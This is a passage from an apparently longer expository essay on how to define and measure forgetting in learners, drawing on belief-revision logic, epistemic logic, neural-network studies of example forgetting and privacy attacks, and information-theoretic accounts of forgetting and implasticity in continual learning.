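A learner can sometimes change its beliefs without losing any information. Brewka's *Declarative Representation of Revision Strategies* gives the example of a man whose friend Peter reports seeing the man's girlfriend, Anne, at dinner with somebody else. Anne says she was at home. The man doesn't know whom to believe until he finds out that Anne has a twin sister, who was at dinner with her own boyfriend. He then stops worrying, but he still remembers what Peter told him. In Brewka's system, a learner revises its state only by adding to it, and what it accepts depends on how it ranks the reliability of everything it holds.

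Brewka's system also shows how a learner can lose information without any change in what it accepts. Suppose it has heard the same statement from two sources. While it trusts the better source, it can delete the other's report and still accept all the same statements. But if the better source later turns out to be unreliable, the learner will no longer have the other report to support the statement.

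The more usual approach, which began with Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson in 1985, treats the state as the set of accepted statements and everything that follows from them. To revise the set is to add a statement and remove whatever contradicts it. To contract it is to give up a statement without accepting its opposite. Delgrande, Jin and Pelletier (2014), in *Compositional Belief Update*, state the link between the two, known as the Levi identity:

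ψ * μ = (ψ − not-μ) and μ.

To revise its beliefs to include a claim it thought was false, a learner first gives up the belief that the claim is false, a step called contraction, and then adds the claim. A measure that counted every contraction as forgetting would therefore penalize a learner whenever it changed its mind on good evidence.

Logicians use "forgetting" for a different operation, which goes back to George Boole in 1854. To forget p in ψ, the learner writes ψ once with p replaced by "true" and once with p replaced by "false", and believes only that one of the two holds:

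forget(ψ, p) = ψ[p = true] or ψ[p = false].

Suppose the learner believes "the train is late and it is snowing". Replacing "the train is late" with "true" leaves "it is snowing". Replacing it with "false" gives a statement that can't be true. At least one of the two results must hold, and the second can't, so the learner still believes it is snowing but has no view on whether the train is late.

Contraction could also leave the learner with q, but it doesn't have to. The rules require only that the learner stop believing p and be able to recover its old beliefs by accepting p again. Some logicians reject the second condition. Depending on which beliefs it holds most firmly, the learner might keep only "if the train is late, it is snowing". The two operations differ more clearly when the learner never believed p.

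| The learner believes | After giving up p | After forgetting p |
|---|---|---|
| p and q | q, "if p then q", or "p if and only if q" | q |
| q, but not p | q, but not p | q |
| p or q | p or q | nothing |

In the second row, "not p" means the learner believes the train is on time. Contraction by p changes nothing there or in the last row, since the learner has no belief in p to give up. Forgetting p removes everything the learner believed about whether the train is late, including how lateness relates to snow. Delgrande and colleagues illustrate the difference with the nursery rhyme about Cock Robin. For contraction, a person asks what to believe if they can no longer support the belief that the cook killed him, and for forgetting, they ask what to believe if their language had no concept of killing.

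### What logicians count as forgetting

James Delgrande made the second idea into a general account in 2017. Becker, Kern-Isberner and colleagues (2021), in *Forgetting Formulas and Signature Elements in Epistemic States*, give his definition as

F(Γ, P) = Cn(Γ) ∩ L_{Σ∖P}.

The learner keeps every conclusion of its beliefs, Γ, that it can state without the terms in P. These conclusions are Cn(Γ) ∩ L_{Σ∖P}, where Cn(Γ) is everything that follows from Γ and L_{Σ∖P} is the language without those terms.

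In one example, the learner knows four things about an animal: if it is a penguin, it is a bird; if it flies, it is a bird; if it flies, it isn't a penguin; and if it doesn't fly, it is either a penguin or not a bird. That leaves three possibilities: a penguin that can't fly, a flying bird of another kind, and a flightless animal that isn't a bird. After forgetting "penguin", the learner still knows that anything that flies is a bird and that birds may or may not fly, but it no longer knows that the flightless birds are penguins.

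Delgrande lists seven properties that he considers right and desirable for forgetting. For example, forgetting never produces new beliefs, forgetting the same term twice has no further effect, and the order in which one forgets several terms doesn't matter. But people don't always forget this way. Spohn notes that someone can forget that a possibility is still open and so become sure of the ones that remain. A detective who forgets about one of two suspects may become certain that the other is guilty, which is a new belief.

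Becker and colleagues extend Delgrande's account to learners that rank situations by plausibility. To forget a term p, the learner merges each pair of situations that differ only in p and gives the result the rank of the more plausible one. This resembles marginalizing in probability theory, which adds up the probabilities of the two situations. Becker and colleagues prove that this method keeps at least as much information as any other that satisfies their extended version of Delgrande's properties. But when they apply the same properties to forgetting a particular statement instead of a term, only trivial operations satisfy them. They take this as evidence that forgetting a term is essentially different from giving up a belief.

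Delgrande says that contraction should not count as forgetting. Becker and colleagues side with a 2019 framework by Christoph Beierle and others, which distinguishes several cognitively different kinds of forgetting and is meant to capture the everyday sense of the word. The broader view seems more useful here. A pupil who has forgotten that Canberra is the capital of Australia still understands the question and still knows the capital of France, which looks much more like contraction. Delgrande's operation is a better model of losing a concept, as when a neural network can no longer tell yellow things from curved ones. Neither operation represents why a belief was removed, so the result of a contraction is the same whether the learner's memory failed or it discovered that its only source had lied.

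### Perfect recall

Epistemic logic, the study of what agents know and how their knowledge changes, has a standard for losing nothing at all. An agent has perfect recall if it can never confuse two histories that it could once tell apart. When the agent always knows what time it is, logicians can write this as

K(next φ) → next K(φ).

Perfect recall requires that if an agent knows φ will be true at the next moment, then at the next moment it knows that φ is true. Talbott's diner knows at the table that tomorrow it will be true that they had spaghetti the night before. If they don't know this tomorrow, they lack perfect recall. The traveller to Shangri-La also lacks perfect recall, despite having a perfect memory, because they can no longer tell which of the two roads they took.

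Someone with perfect recall can still change their mind about the present. Ruth can know at eight o'clock that Tom's light is on and not know at nine whether it is still on. This is consistent with perfect recall as long as she knows at nine that the light was on at eight.

But perfect recall is too strict a standard for defining forgetting. The coin program fails it because its counts don't record the order of the tosses, even though the program didn't need the order. Perfect recall is also all or nothing, so it can't be used to compare how much two forgetful learners have lost. Spohn derives a similar condition, perfect memory, by applying Reflection to a person's opinions about their own opinions. Under this condition, someone whose beliefs have only improved must be certain of exactly what they used to think. Spohn calls this "a suspiciously strong consequence", but defends it by arguing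 that anyone unsure of their former opinion has forgotten something.

### A test for justified change

Reflection gives a more practical test. Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell asked when we can treat a change in credences as conditionalization on some evidence, even if we don't know what the evidence was. For a single change among finitely many possibilities, the only requirement is that no possibility with a probability of zero gains any. This test is very weak, but the traveller to Shangri-La fails it, because the sea route had a probability of zero on the mountain road and gained some later.

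*Superconditioning* (2024) extends the result to a set of credences that a learner might move to. We can treat such changes as conditionalization if and only if they satisfy a generalized form of Reflection. Ruth's credences satisfy it because her initial 80 percent is a weighted average of the 50 and 100 percent she might end up with. The diner's credences don't, because the initial credence is 100 percent and the only possible later one is 10 percent.

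A learner that fails this test must be making some unjustified updates, but one that passes may be making them too. The man who takes a pill to become certain of heads or tails passes, because his later credences would make sense if he were going to see the coin. A tester can discover that he won't see it only by knowing what evidence he actually gets.

With the evidence and a starting point, the tester can calculate what the learner should believe and compare it with what the learner does believe. Suppose the diner who has forgotten the meal and found the tin is now 40 percent sure of having had spaghetti. With everything they had ever learned, they would be 100 percent sure, but the evidence they still have supports only about 18 percent. The lost evidence therefore accounts for a drop of 82 points, and the diner is overconfident by 22. The tester would see a fall of 60 points, which is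 82 minus 22.

The calculation requires a prior, meaning the credences the learner started with. Suppose Ruth sees the light and says she is 20 percent sure Tom is away. A tester who assumes she started at 80 percent would expect her to say 50, and would suspect that she has forgotten the suitcase. A tester who assumes she started at 50 would see a correct update. If Spohn is right that nobody has shown which prior is the rational one, the tester can't choose between them by working out where a reasonable person would start. The natural choice is Ruth's own earlier credence, even if it was foolish, because the tester wants to find out whether she has lost something, not whether her earlier credence was justified.

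The tester also has to decide what counts as evidence. If everything the traveller to Shangri-La ever saw counts, the traveller should still be certain of having taken the mountain road, and the fall in confidence to 1/2 is a loss. But if the evidence is limited to what the traveller can now rely on, 1/2 is the right level of confidence and the test detects no problem.

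## Can a learner forget something it was never shown?

Programs that learn to read handwritten digits are trained on one set of images and tested on another. MNIST, the standard collection, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Suppose a network reads 98 percent of the test images correctly, trains on something else, and then reads only 60 percent correctly. Suppose also that brief retraining doesn't restore the ability, so the knowledge isn't just hidden. The network has lost the ability to read many of the test images, but it can't have forgotten the images themselves, as a person forgets a face, because it never trained on them.

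Sanati and colleagues want a definition of forgetting to cover this kind of loss. A definition that left it out would miss most of what people want from a network, since people have already labelled the 60,000 training digits and need the network to read new ones.

### Examples, facts, rules and skills

A child learning English hears examples, such as "we walked to the shop". She learns the fact that the past tense of "go" is "went", the rule that most verbs take "-ed" in the past tense, and the skill of talking. She can lose one of these and keep the others. Most adults have lost nearly every sentence they heard as children, but they can still form the past tense of a verb that is new to them, such as "blick".

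Each kind of loss needs a different test. To test whether a learner remembers a sentence, we could ask her to pick it out from similar ones. One question may be enough to test memory of a fact. Testing a rule, such as adding "-ed" to form the past tense, requires new cases, because she could have memorized "walked". Testing a skill requires a varied sample of performances.

English partly marks this difference by distinguishing forgetting that something is true from forgetting how to do something. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made the distinction famous in 1949 and argued that knowing how does not reduce to knowing facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, "intellectualists" hold that knowing how to do something is just knowing the right sort of fact, while their main opponents hold that it is a kind of ability. If the intellectualists are right, forgetting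 how to do something is one way of forgetting a fact.

David Bzdak argues against them from the case of Henry M., who could no longer retain new facts after brain surgery. Over several days, Henry got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, so he kept the skill even though he forgot that he had practised it. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* defends the opposite view and holds that Henry's case only seems to contradict it. Henry had to understand what he was supposed to trace each time, so the case doesn't show that skill needs no knowledge of facts.

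A definition of forgetting can leave this dispute open, as long as it doesn't require a list of lost facts. If a network has stopped recognising sevens, anyone can test for that loss by showing it new sevens, even though nobody could list the facts it has lost.

An ability can also disappear without any forgetting. A pianist with a broken wrist can't play tonight, but hasn't forgotten how. Similarly, if a network's camera broke, its score would collapse but its state would stay the same. Young (2017), in *Knowledge how, ability, and the type-token distinction*, argues that a person can know how to do something without being able to do it on a particular occasion, but not without the general ability to do that type of thing. Paul Snowdon, in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, doubts that know-how consists in a practical capacity at all.

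### Training examples that come and go

Researchers have also studied how networks lose individual training examples. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, counted what they called forgetting events. If acc is 1 when the network classifies training image i correctly and 0 when it doesn't, a forgetting event happens between steps t and t + 1 when

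acc_i(t) > acc_i(t + 1).

An image counted as forgotten if the network got it right and then got it wrong. The researchers checked each image only when it came up for training again, because checking every image after every step would take too long. This method misses some cases of forgetting. They called an image unforgettable if the network learned it and never got it wrong afterwards.

| Training images | Unforgettable in all five runs | Removable with little effect on test accuracy |
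|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 91.7% | 80% |
| MNIST digits with the pixels scrambled | 75.3% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of thing) | 31.3% | 30% |

For the last column, they removed the images with the fewest forgetting events and trained a new network on the rest. The new network did about as well on the test images. So the first network could probably classify the unforgettable images because they were so typical that what it had learned from other images was enough, not because it remembered them especially well.

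The most forgotten photographs were unusual or ambiguous. When Toneva and colleagues gave a fifth of the photographs random labels, those became the most forgotten, and none was unforgettable. This result makes "forgetting" a doubtful name for what they counted. If a picture of a dog is labelled "cat", and the network learns to say "cat" but later says "dog", they would count that change as forgetting even though the network now gets the animal right.

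The number of these events per image correlated at 0.89 between runs, so they were not just random. The network also tended to misclassify images with more events by a wider margin. Training on one random group of 5,000 photographs lowered the network's performance on another group from the same collection, so networks can lose examples even when the task stays the same.

*Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) followed individual images through the fine-tuning of two image classifiers and tried to fit a decay curve to each one, much as Ebbinghaus had done for nonsense syllables. The curves almost never fitted, because the networks never forgot most of the images. A flat line counted as a perfect fit, so a high average score mainly reflected how many images were never forgotten.

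### Traces that an attacker can find

Whether a network gives the right answer for an example doesn't show whether it remembers that example. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) therefore tested whether someone could tell that a network had trained on a particular example. They used privacy attacks, which try to work out what data went into a model. By their definition, a training procedure (A, α, k)-forgets an example if, k steps after last using it, privacy attack A has a success rate of at most α. For instance, if the attack is to guess whether the network saw a certain photograph, and α is 50 percent, the network has forgotten the photograph once the attacker does no better than a coin toss.

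The researchers trained two copies of a network and gave a few extra examples to only one. They then continued training both on the ordinary data and repeatedly checked whether the attack could tell the copies apart. In one test on photographs, they repeated the extra examples ten times halfway through training. The attack's precision, the share of its "yes" guesses that were right, stayed very high for a while and fell to about 65 percent after ten more passes through the data.

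For speech and text, they inserted made-up secrets and measured how easily an attacker could guess them:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret).

The rank is the true secret's position in a list of all possible secrets, ordered from most to least likely according to the model's predictions. Each additional point of exposure halves the number of guesses an attacker needs. In a speech network trained on each secret 20 times, exposure fell from 14.0 to 5.6 within 10,000 steps, which made the secrets about 330 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 steps, exposure was about 2, only slightly above the level for secrets the network was never trained on. A language model with 110 million parameters lost its secrets within 10,000 steps.

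The networks took longer to lose examples they had seen more often, and longer to lose hard examples than easy ones. Toneva and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with unusual images forgotten most. The two results are compatible because a network may often misclassify an odd photograph while still training on it, but if it has learned the photograph, the trace is easy to detect. Nothing else in the data would have produced the same answer. An ordinary picture of a dog leaves little trace, since the network would have recognised the dog without training on that picture.

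The privacy test has two faults as a general definition of forgetting. It counts an example as forgotten immediately if the network never memorised it, which is reasonable for privacy but not for memory. It also makes forgetting depend on what the attacker knows. In one experiment, Jagielski and colleagues fixed the order of the training data and gave the attacker all of it. The attacker could rerun the training with and without an example and compare the results with the real network. The attacker was right 97 percent of the time, even after 95 passes through the data. An attacker without this knowledge did steadily worse, although the network was the same. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that deterministic training doesn't forget. One could equally say that the trace survived in a form the network could no longer use, like the encrypted counts of the coin program.

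They also acknowledge that a failed attack can't prove that the trace has gone, because a better attack might find it.

### Memory for examples and general ability

A score devised by Vitaly Feldman separates an example's own contribution from what the network could do without it. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026), a study of why image networks do badly on scientific pictures, gives it as

mem(x, y) = P(correct | trained with the example) − P(correct | trained without it).

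Suppose a network classifies an ordinary picture of a dog correctly 99 percent of the time if it trained on that picture, and 98 percent of the time if it didn't. The score is the difference, 0.01. For a very odd picture, the figures might be 90 and 10 percent, which gives a score of 0.80. The accuracy without the example reflects general ability, and the difference is memory for the example. An exact calculation needs new training runs for every example, so the study removed only the hardest 5 percent of them.

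Researchers can change how well a language model predicts text it has seen while barely affecting how well it predicts unseen text. *Memory Dial* (2026) describes a way of training language models with an adjustable pressure to memorise. As the pressure rose, the models' loss on text they had seen fell from 2.41 to 1.74 (lower means better predictions), while their loss on unseen text stayed at about 2.56. A model could presumably also lose the extra memory without getting worse at predicting new text.

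Loss does not directly measure ability, because it also rises when a model merely becomes badly calibrated. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) therefore also used five tasks to test a method for reducing forgetting. Further training on new data lowered a 6.9-billion-parameter model's score on these tasks by 3.21 points without the method and by 0.52 points with it. The method reduced the drop in scores by about 84 percent and the rise in loss by 74 percent. In this case, the rise in loss reflected a real decline in ability.

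### A loss that improves the learner

In a single-author preprint, Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, splits forgetting of an old task into two parts. If ΔL is the rise in loss on the old task after the learner trains on a new one, then

knowledge loss = ΔL_test

memorization loss = ΔL_train − ΔL_test.

L_train is the loss on the old task's training examples, and L_test is the loss on fresh examples of the same task. Störk tried this on a model with enough parameters to fit every training label exactly, including deliberately wrong ones. Over ten runs, learning a new task on average raised L_train by 1.99 and lowered L_test by 3.37. The knowledge loss was therefore −3.37 and the memorization loss 5.36. The model had become better at the old task, even though its loss on the training data suggested that it had forgotten a lot.

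An identity in the preprint explains how this can happen. If the loss is half the squared error, r is the model's old error on an input and Δf is the change in its prediction, then

ΔL = average of (Δf × r) + ½ × average of (Δf)².

A model that fits its training data perfectly has r = 0 on that data, so any change in its predictions there raises the training loss. On new data, r usually isn't zero, so a change in its predictions can reduce the error.

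For example, suppose the correct value for some input is 6, but the input is mistakenly labeled 10. The model learns to predict 10, and predicts 9 for a similar new input whose correct value is also 6. Training on another task then lowers both predictions by 2. The training loss rises from 0 to 2, because the model now predicts 8 and the label is 10. On the new input, the error falls from 3 to 1, so the loss falls from 4.5 to 0.5.

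Störk also compared two ways of blocking updates that would harm the old task. One measured harm on the training data, and the other on held-out examples. The final loss on fresh data was 22.0 using the training data and 8.3 using held-out examples, which also let the model learn the new task better. The advantage disappeared when only 30 examples were held out, too few to give a reliable signal.

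Störk concludes that part of what benchmarks report as catastrophic forgetting is the removal of noise. The experiment makes this plausible, but we can't use it to estimate how large that part is, because Störk added the noise and few public benchmarks have as many wrong labels.

The name "memorization loss" can also be misleading. A model that has learned Anna's birthday can't use it to predict anyone else's. If the fresh examples are about other people, the model could forget every birthday it knew and its knowledge loss would still be zero. The split makes sense only if the fresh examples include new questions about the same people.

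### Learning as throwing things away

Some researchers argue that discarding detail is a large part of what learning is. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, compare the training of a language model to making an MP3 file, which drops sounds that people can't hear. They use a theory called the Information Bottleneck. Let X be the text a model is reading, Y the text that comes next, and Z the model's internal representation. I(X;Z) measures how much Z reveals about X, and I(Y;Z) how much it reveals about Y. The ideal representation minimises

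I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z),

where β sets how much prediction matters relative to brevity. The theory predicts that a network first gains information about the output and then sheds information about the input.

Conklin and colleagues found this pattern in a model with seven billion parameters. A one-billion-parameter version completed the first phase but not the second, and drifted slowly away from the ideal. Across 47 models, the ratio I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z) had a correlation of 0.52 with scores on six benchmarks, but I(Y;Z) by itself did not predict the scores.

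The correlation doesn't show that compression caused the better scores. Earlier studies of smaller networks found that the compression phase can depend on technical details of the network, and that networks can generalise without it. The measurements are also estimates from a sample of 10,000 texts, and cover only a few words of context at a time. With longer contexts, the seven-billion-parameter model lost information about the next words as well as the previous ones, so some of what it lost was useful for prediction.

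A more basic problem with using I(X;Z) to define forgetting is that it concerns the text a model is reading now, not its memory of past text. A model could ignore the exact wording of most sentences it reads and still recite some of its training data.

Fountas, Oomerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Why the Brain Consolidates*, apply a similar idea to stored memories. They propose that the brain goes over its memories during sleep and rest and removes what doesn't help to predict anything. After a visit to a restaurant, for instance, a person might lose the lighting and the background noise but keep what predicts the quality of the meal. A step from memory Z to memory Z′ counts as predictive forgetting if

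I(X;Z′ | Y) ≤ I(X;Z | Y) and I(Y;Z′) ≥ I(Y;Z) − ε.

The first condition is that the new memory holds no more detail about the experience, X, beyond what the outcome, Y, already reveals. The second is that it predicts the outcome almost as well as before, with a loss of at most ε.

They connect this to a theorem about the gap between a learner's performance on training data and on new data. The gap is at most about

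√((I(X;Z | Y) + C)/n),

where n is the number of training examples and C reflects the complexity of the part that forms the memories. Removing useless detail lowers this ceiling. A low ceiling isn't enough by itself, since a learner that remembers nothing has no gap either, which is why the second condition is needed.

In their simulations, networks repeatedly revised their stored codes for images without seeing the images again. Accuracy rose and the gap shrank on five sets of pictures. In another simulation, the benefit appeared mainly in networks with large codes, which had room to memorise noise. These results are about artificial networks, and the paper lists tests that might confirm the theory in brains. Fountas and colleagues also point out that consolidation sometimes strengthens false memories, and that the hippocampus may keep details the cortex drops, in which case the person might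 still remember the lighting.

### Is dropping useless detail forgetting?

Suppose the restaurant had green walls, a detail that never mattered to the diner and never will. On Monday the diner could have told you the colour, but by Friday they can't.

If a friend asks about the walls on Friday, the diner would naturally answer "I've forgotten", although one could say they have forgotten nothing because none of the predictions they care about has changed. A detail is also useless only for certain questions. If the police later need to know which restaurant the diner was in, the green walls could identify it.

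Counting every lost detail as forgetting makes the definition too broad. The coin program would then forget something with nearly every toss, even while working exactly as it should. A measure based on this definition would mostly record harmless losses.

It seems better to state which questions matter and to count a loss when the learner could answer one of them before and no longer can because its state has changed. By this definition, the diner has forgotten the colour of the walls but nothing about the quality of the food. A loss counts whether or not it does harm. In Störk's experiment, the model lost the faulty labels and was better off without them.

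A network can forget how to read a handwritten digit it was never shown, because the questions can include ones the learner has never met. The choice of questions also depends on the purpose. An engineer may care only about new digits, while a person whose handwriting was in the training set may want to know whether anyone can still tell that it was there.

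## Can forgetting be defined as lost information about the future?

To call a lost detail useless, we need to know what the learner could have used it for. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) defines forgetting as the loss of information that would have helped the learner predict what it observes later. Sanati and colleagues instead measure how far a learner's predictions shift when it trains on those same predictions, so they don't need to know what will happen.

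### Bits, nats and shared information

Suppose the evening train leaves from platform 1 or platform 2, with equal probability. Entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty, is

H(B) = −Σ P(b) log P(b),

where the sum runs over the possible values b. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and the platform has an entropy of 1 bit. If platform 1 were 90 percent likely, the entropy would be only 0.47 bits. Kumar and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

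The mutual information of B and C is the amount by which learning C reduces the uncertainty about B:

I(B; C) = H(B) − H(B | C).

A note that always gives the right platform provides 1 bit about it, and a note that is wrong one time in ten provides 0.53 bits.

Conditional mutual information is what C adds for someone who already knows D:

I(B; C | D) = H(B | D) − H(B | C, D).

If the ticket also shows the platform, the note adds nothing, so the figure is zero. But conditioning can raise the figure too. Suppose the ticket gives the platform in code and the note contains only the key. The note alone gives no information about the platform, but it gives one bit to someone who has the ticket.

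### What a learner drops and what it never takes in

Kumar and colleagues write U_t for the learner's state and O_t for its observation at time t. When the learner updates its state from U_{t−1} to U_t,

forgetting = I(future; U_{t−1} | U_t, O_t).

This is the information about the future that was in the previous state but is in neither the new state nor the new observation. The companion term is implasticity, the failure to take in useful information from a new observation:

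implasticity = I(future; O_t | U_t).

For example, a program that can store only one bit has used it to record the train's platform. It then receives information about whether the station café is open, and must choose which fact to keep.

| What happens | Forgetting | Implasticity |
|---|---|---|
| The program replaces the platform with the café, and the future depends on the platform | 1 bit | 0 |
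| It does the same, but nothing in the future depends on the platform | 0 | 0 |
| The announcement repeats the platform, on which the future depends, but the program saves only the café | 0 | 1 bit |
| The program keeps the platform and ignores the café, on which the future also depends | 0 | 1 bit |

If the future depends on both facts, the program has to lose one bit whatever it does. Researchers call this the stability-plasticity dilemma.

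In the third row, the program had the platform in memory, received it again, and then lost it, yet none of this counts as forgetting. This is because of a convention about the order of counting. The total loss is the information about the future that the old state and the observation together provide beyond the new state. Kumar and colleagues first count what the observation adds, and then what the old state adds to that. In the opposite order, the same bit would count as forgetting. The order doesn't affect the total, only how much of it we call forgetting.

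The size of the loss also depends on how likely the lost fact is to matter in the future. If there is only a 1 percent chance that the platform will ever matter, forgetting it loses 0.01 bits of information about the future. These probabilities represent the uncertainty of the learner's designer, so two designers with different expectations could assign different amounts of forgetting to the same program.

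### Why the two terms add up to the prediction error

Kumar and colleagues compare two predictions of the next outcome, Y_{t+1}. One is the best prediction anyone could make from the learner's entire history, and the other is the best prediction from its present state. They score each by the logarithm of the probability it gives to what actually happens. The average gap between the scores is

error = H(Y_{t+1} | U_t) − H(Y_{t+1} | history) = I(Y_{t+1}; history | U_t).

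The second step holds because the learner made its state from its history, so someone who knows the history learns nothing more about the outcome from the state. The error is therefore the information about the outcome that is in the history but missing from the state.

This information must have gone missing at some earlier update. At update s, the learner had U_{s−1} and O_s, and it kept only U_s. The chain rule, which splits information into what one source provides and what the next one adds, gives

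error = Σ I(Y_{t+1}; U_{s−1}, O_s | U_s, O_{s+1}, …, O_t),

summed over all updates up to t. The later observations appear after the bar so that the learner isn't charged for anything they supply again. A second use of the chain rule divides each term into a part for the observation, which is implasticity, and a part for the old state, which is forgetting.

This sum counts all the past losses that affect one prediction, whereas the definitions above count the effects of one loss on all future predictions. Over a long run, both give the same total. For example, if a program drops a fact on Monday and needs it on Friday, we can count the lost bit under Monday's update or Friday's error without changing the week's total.

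The result needs several assumptions. The learner must build each state from the last state and the new observation alone, apart from unrelated noise, and its outputs must not affect what it observes. The simple formulas of 2023 also assume that the states and observations have settled into a steady statistical pattern, and that the inputs the learner has to judge are independent of its history. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, remove these last two conditions by averaging over a long run. (Their theorem as printed pairs each new state with the wrong observation, but the proof uses the right one.)

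The learner must also make the best possible use of its state. If it doesn't, it has a further error, which Kumar and colleagues call inferential and count separately. A network that still stores a fact but answers wrongly would have this error, which would not count as forgetting.

### Tracking a drifting quantity

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a learner that tracks a hidden quantity, such as the temperature of a room, from noisy readings:

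θ_{t+1} = ηθ_t + V_{t+1} and Y_{t+1} = θ_t + W_{t+1}.

θ is the hidden quantity, Y is the reading, and V and W are random. The persistence, η, sets how slowly θ drifts. Half of any departure from the average fades within about seven steps when η is 0.9, and within about 69 when η is 0.99. The standard deviation is 1 for θ and 0.5 for the noise in the readings.

The learner keeps a running estimate, U, and moves it part of the way towards each new reading:

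U_{t+1} = U_t + α(Y_{t+1} − U_t) + Q_{t+1}.

The step size, α, is the weight given to the new reading. Q is the rounding error of a limited memory, which Kumar and colleagues approximate as random noise. They set the noise level so that the estimate holds 2 nats (about 2.9 bits) of information about past readings.

They plot the results without listing them, but their formulas give these values, in nats per step:

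| Persistence | Step size | Forgetting | Implasticity | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.176 | 0.177 |
| 0.95 | 0.47 (best) | 0.013 | 0.003 | 0.016 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.051 | 0.001 | 0.052 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 (best) | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| 0.99 | 0.25 (best) | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.025 |

With a persistence of 0.95, the full history would provide 0.51 nats of information about the next reading. A learner with a small step size forgets almost nothing but misses a third of this information because it barely responds to new readings. A larger step size reduces implasticity and increases forgetting, though both trends reverse slightly when the step size is very close to 1.

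The best step size is smaller when the hidden quantity drifts slowly, because old readings stay relevant for longer. Kumar and colleagues also prove that the best step size doesn't depend on how much memory the learner has. At each of the three best step sizes, forgetting makes up about 80 percent of the remaining error, so getting the most accurate predictions means accepting much more forgetting than the minimum.

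### Why an exact memory never forgets

If the learner could store its estimate with unlimited precision, it would never forget anything on this definition. Without rounding, the update is U_t = (1 − α)U_{t−1} + αY_t, and anyone who knows the new estimate and the new reading can work backwards:

U_{t−1} = (U_t − αY_t)/(1 − α).

Suppose the old estimate is 10, the reading is 20 and the step size is 0.9. The new estimate is 19. Subtracting 0.9 × 20 from 19 leaves 1, and dividing by 0.1 gives back the 10. Since the new state and the observation together determine the old state, the old state adds no information, and forgetting is zero for any step size below 1. But if the learner rounds its estimates to whole numbers, every old estimate from 6 to 14 becomes 19, so the new estimate and the reading no longer determine the old one.

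The exact learner still makes errors if its step size is wrong. With a persistence of 0.95 and a step size of 0.8, its error is 0.038 nats, all of it implasticity. This label is strange, because the learner already gives the newest reading too much weight. The formula classifies the error this way because someone who knew the newest reading could subtract its contribution, recover the old estimate and combine the two properly. With 2 nats of memory, nearly all the error at the same step size is forgetting. The split between implasticity and forgetting therefore depends heavily on how precisely the learner stores its state.

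The coin program avoids both kinds of loss. If its counts are 8 and 5 and we know the last toss was a tail, we can recover the previous counts of 8 and 4, and the order of the tosses doesn't help predict later ones. But the program can avoid both losses only because its counts can grow without limit. Under its prior, every possible number of heads is equally likely, so the heads count takes about 10 bits to store after a thousand tosses and 20 after a million. A program with a fixed memory would eventually have to round its counts.

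A neural network's training step resembles the tracking update. If the steps are small enough and the arithmetic is exact, one could in principle recover the old weights from the new weights and the training example. A network could then stop giving any of its old answers without forgetting anything in this sense. Jagielski and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about deterministic training. Kumar and colleagues avoid it by limiting how much information the state may hold, and argue that large networks use only a fraction of their storage for what they have learned from data. But the amount of forgetting under the definition then depends on the size of that limit.

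### Losing the past and losing the future

Most research on continual learning looks backwards, and asks how much a learner still has of what it once learned. *Context Channel Capacity* (2026) considers a network that learns a series of unrelated tasks, and measures the information that its parameters, θ, still contain about the data from the first task, D_1. After K tasks,

I(θ_K; D_1) ≤ I(θ_{K−1}; D_1) ≤ … ≤ I(θ_1; D_1).

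This amount of information can never rise, because the network sees D_1 only once and the later data are unrelated to it. But the inequalities also allow it to stay the same, so they don't prove the paper's claim that forgetting is inevitable. Loss becomes unavoidable only once the network is full.

Another backward-looking definition, which Sanati and colleagues attribute to He and Lin (2020), measures forgetting as the number of extra bits a learner's updated model needs to describe its old data. If the model once gave a sentence a probability of 1/8 and now gives it 1/32, the description grows from 3 bits to 5. The description can also get shorter, since later learning may make the old data easier to predict.

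Forgetting an old hotel room number is a loss on these backward-looking measures, but not on the forward-looking measure unless the number will matter again. Kumar and colleagues (2024) defend the forward-looking measure, arguing that a learner with limited memory in a very large world has to discard most of what it observes. A digital assistant can safely lose the details of a politician who has left office, but it should keep what it knows about ice cream through the winter. The forward-looking measure also covers lost abilities, since a network may later encounter handwritten digits that it has never seen.

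Looking ahead also changes how serious it is to forget something that the learner can relearn. Suppose the program has forgotten the train's platform, but the station will announce it again before the train leaves. The program loses one bit when it fails to predict the announcement, and nothing after that. In the 2023 paper, Kumar and colleagues give the example of a software engineer who has forgotten a programming language but quickly relearns it for a year-long project. A test the day before the project would make this loss look much more serious than it turned out to be.

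A learner that never changes its state forgets nothing, but its implasticity will be above zero if new observations continue to contain useful information that it lacks. Kumar and colleagues concluded in 2024 that a learner with limited memory should never stop learning in such a world. Chaudhry and colleagues reported intransigence alongside forgetting for a similar reason, though they measured intransigence by accuracy on new tasks.

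### From simple examples to real networks

Wen, Precup and colleagues (2025), in *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning*, extend the tracking example to learners that follow many quantities at once. For a single quantity, the smallest average squared error that a learner can reach with B nats of memory is

M + e^(−2B) × (Σ − M),

where Σ is the error with no memory and M the error with unlimited memory. Each extra nat divides the avoidable part of the error by about 7.4.

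A learner tracking several quantities must divide its memory among them. In one of their cases, it tracks 300 quantities, a hundred each with persistence 0.99, 0.95 and 0.9. All receive random pushes of the same size, so the slowest ones drift furthest from their average. The formulas of Wen and colleagues imply that the learner should use roughly its first 80 nats of memory only for the slowest hundred. Kumar and colleagues would call its losses on the other 200 implasticity, because it never takes in anything about them that it could forget.

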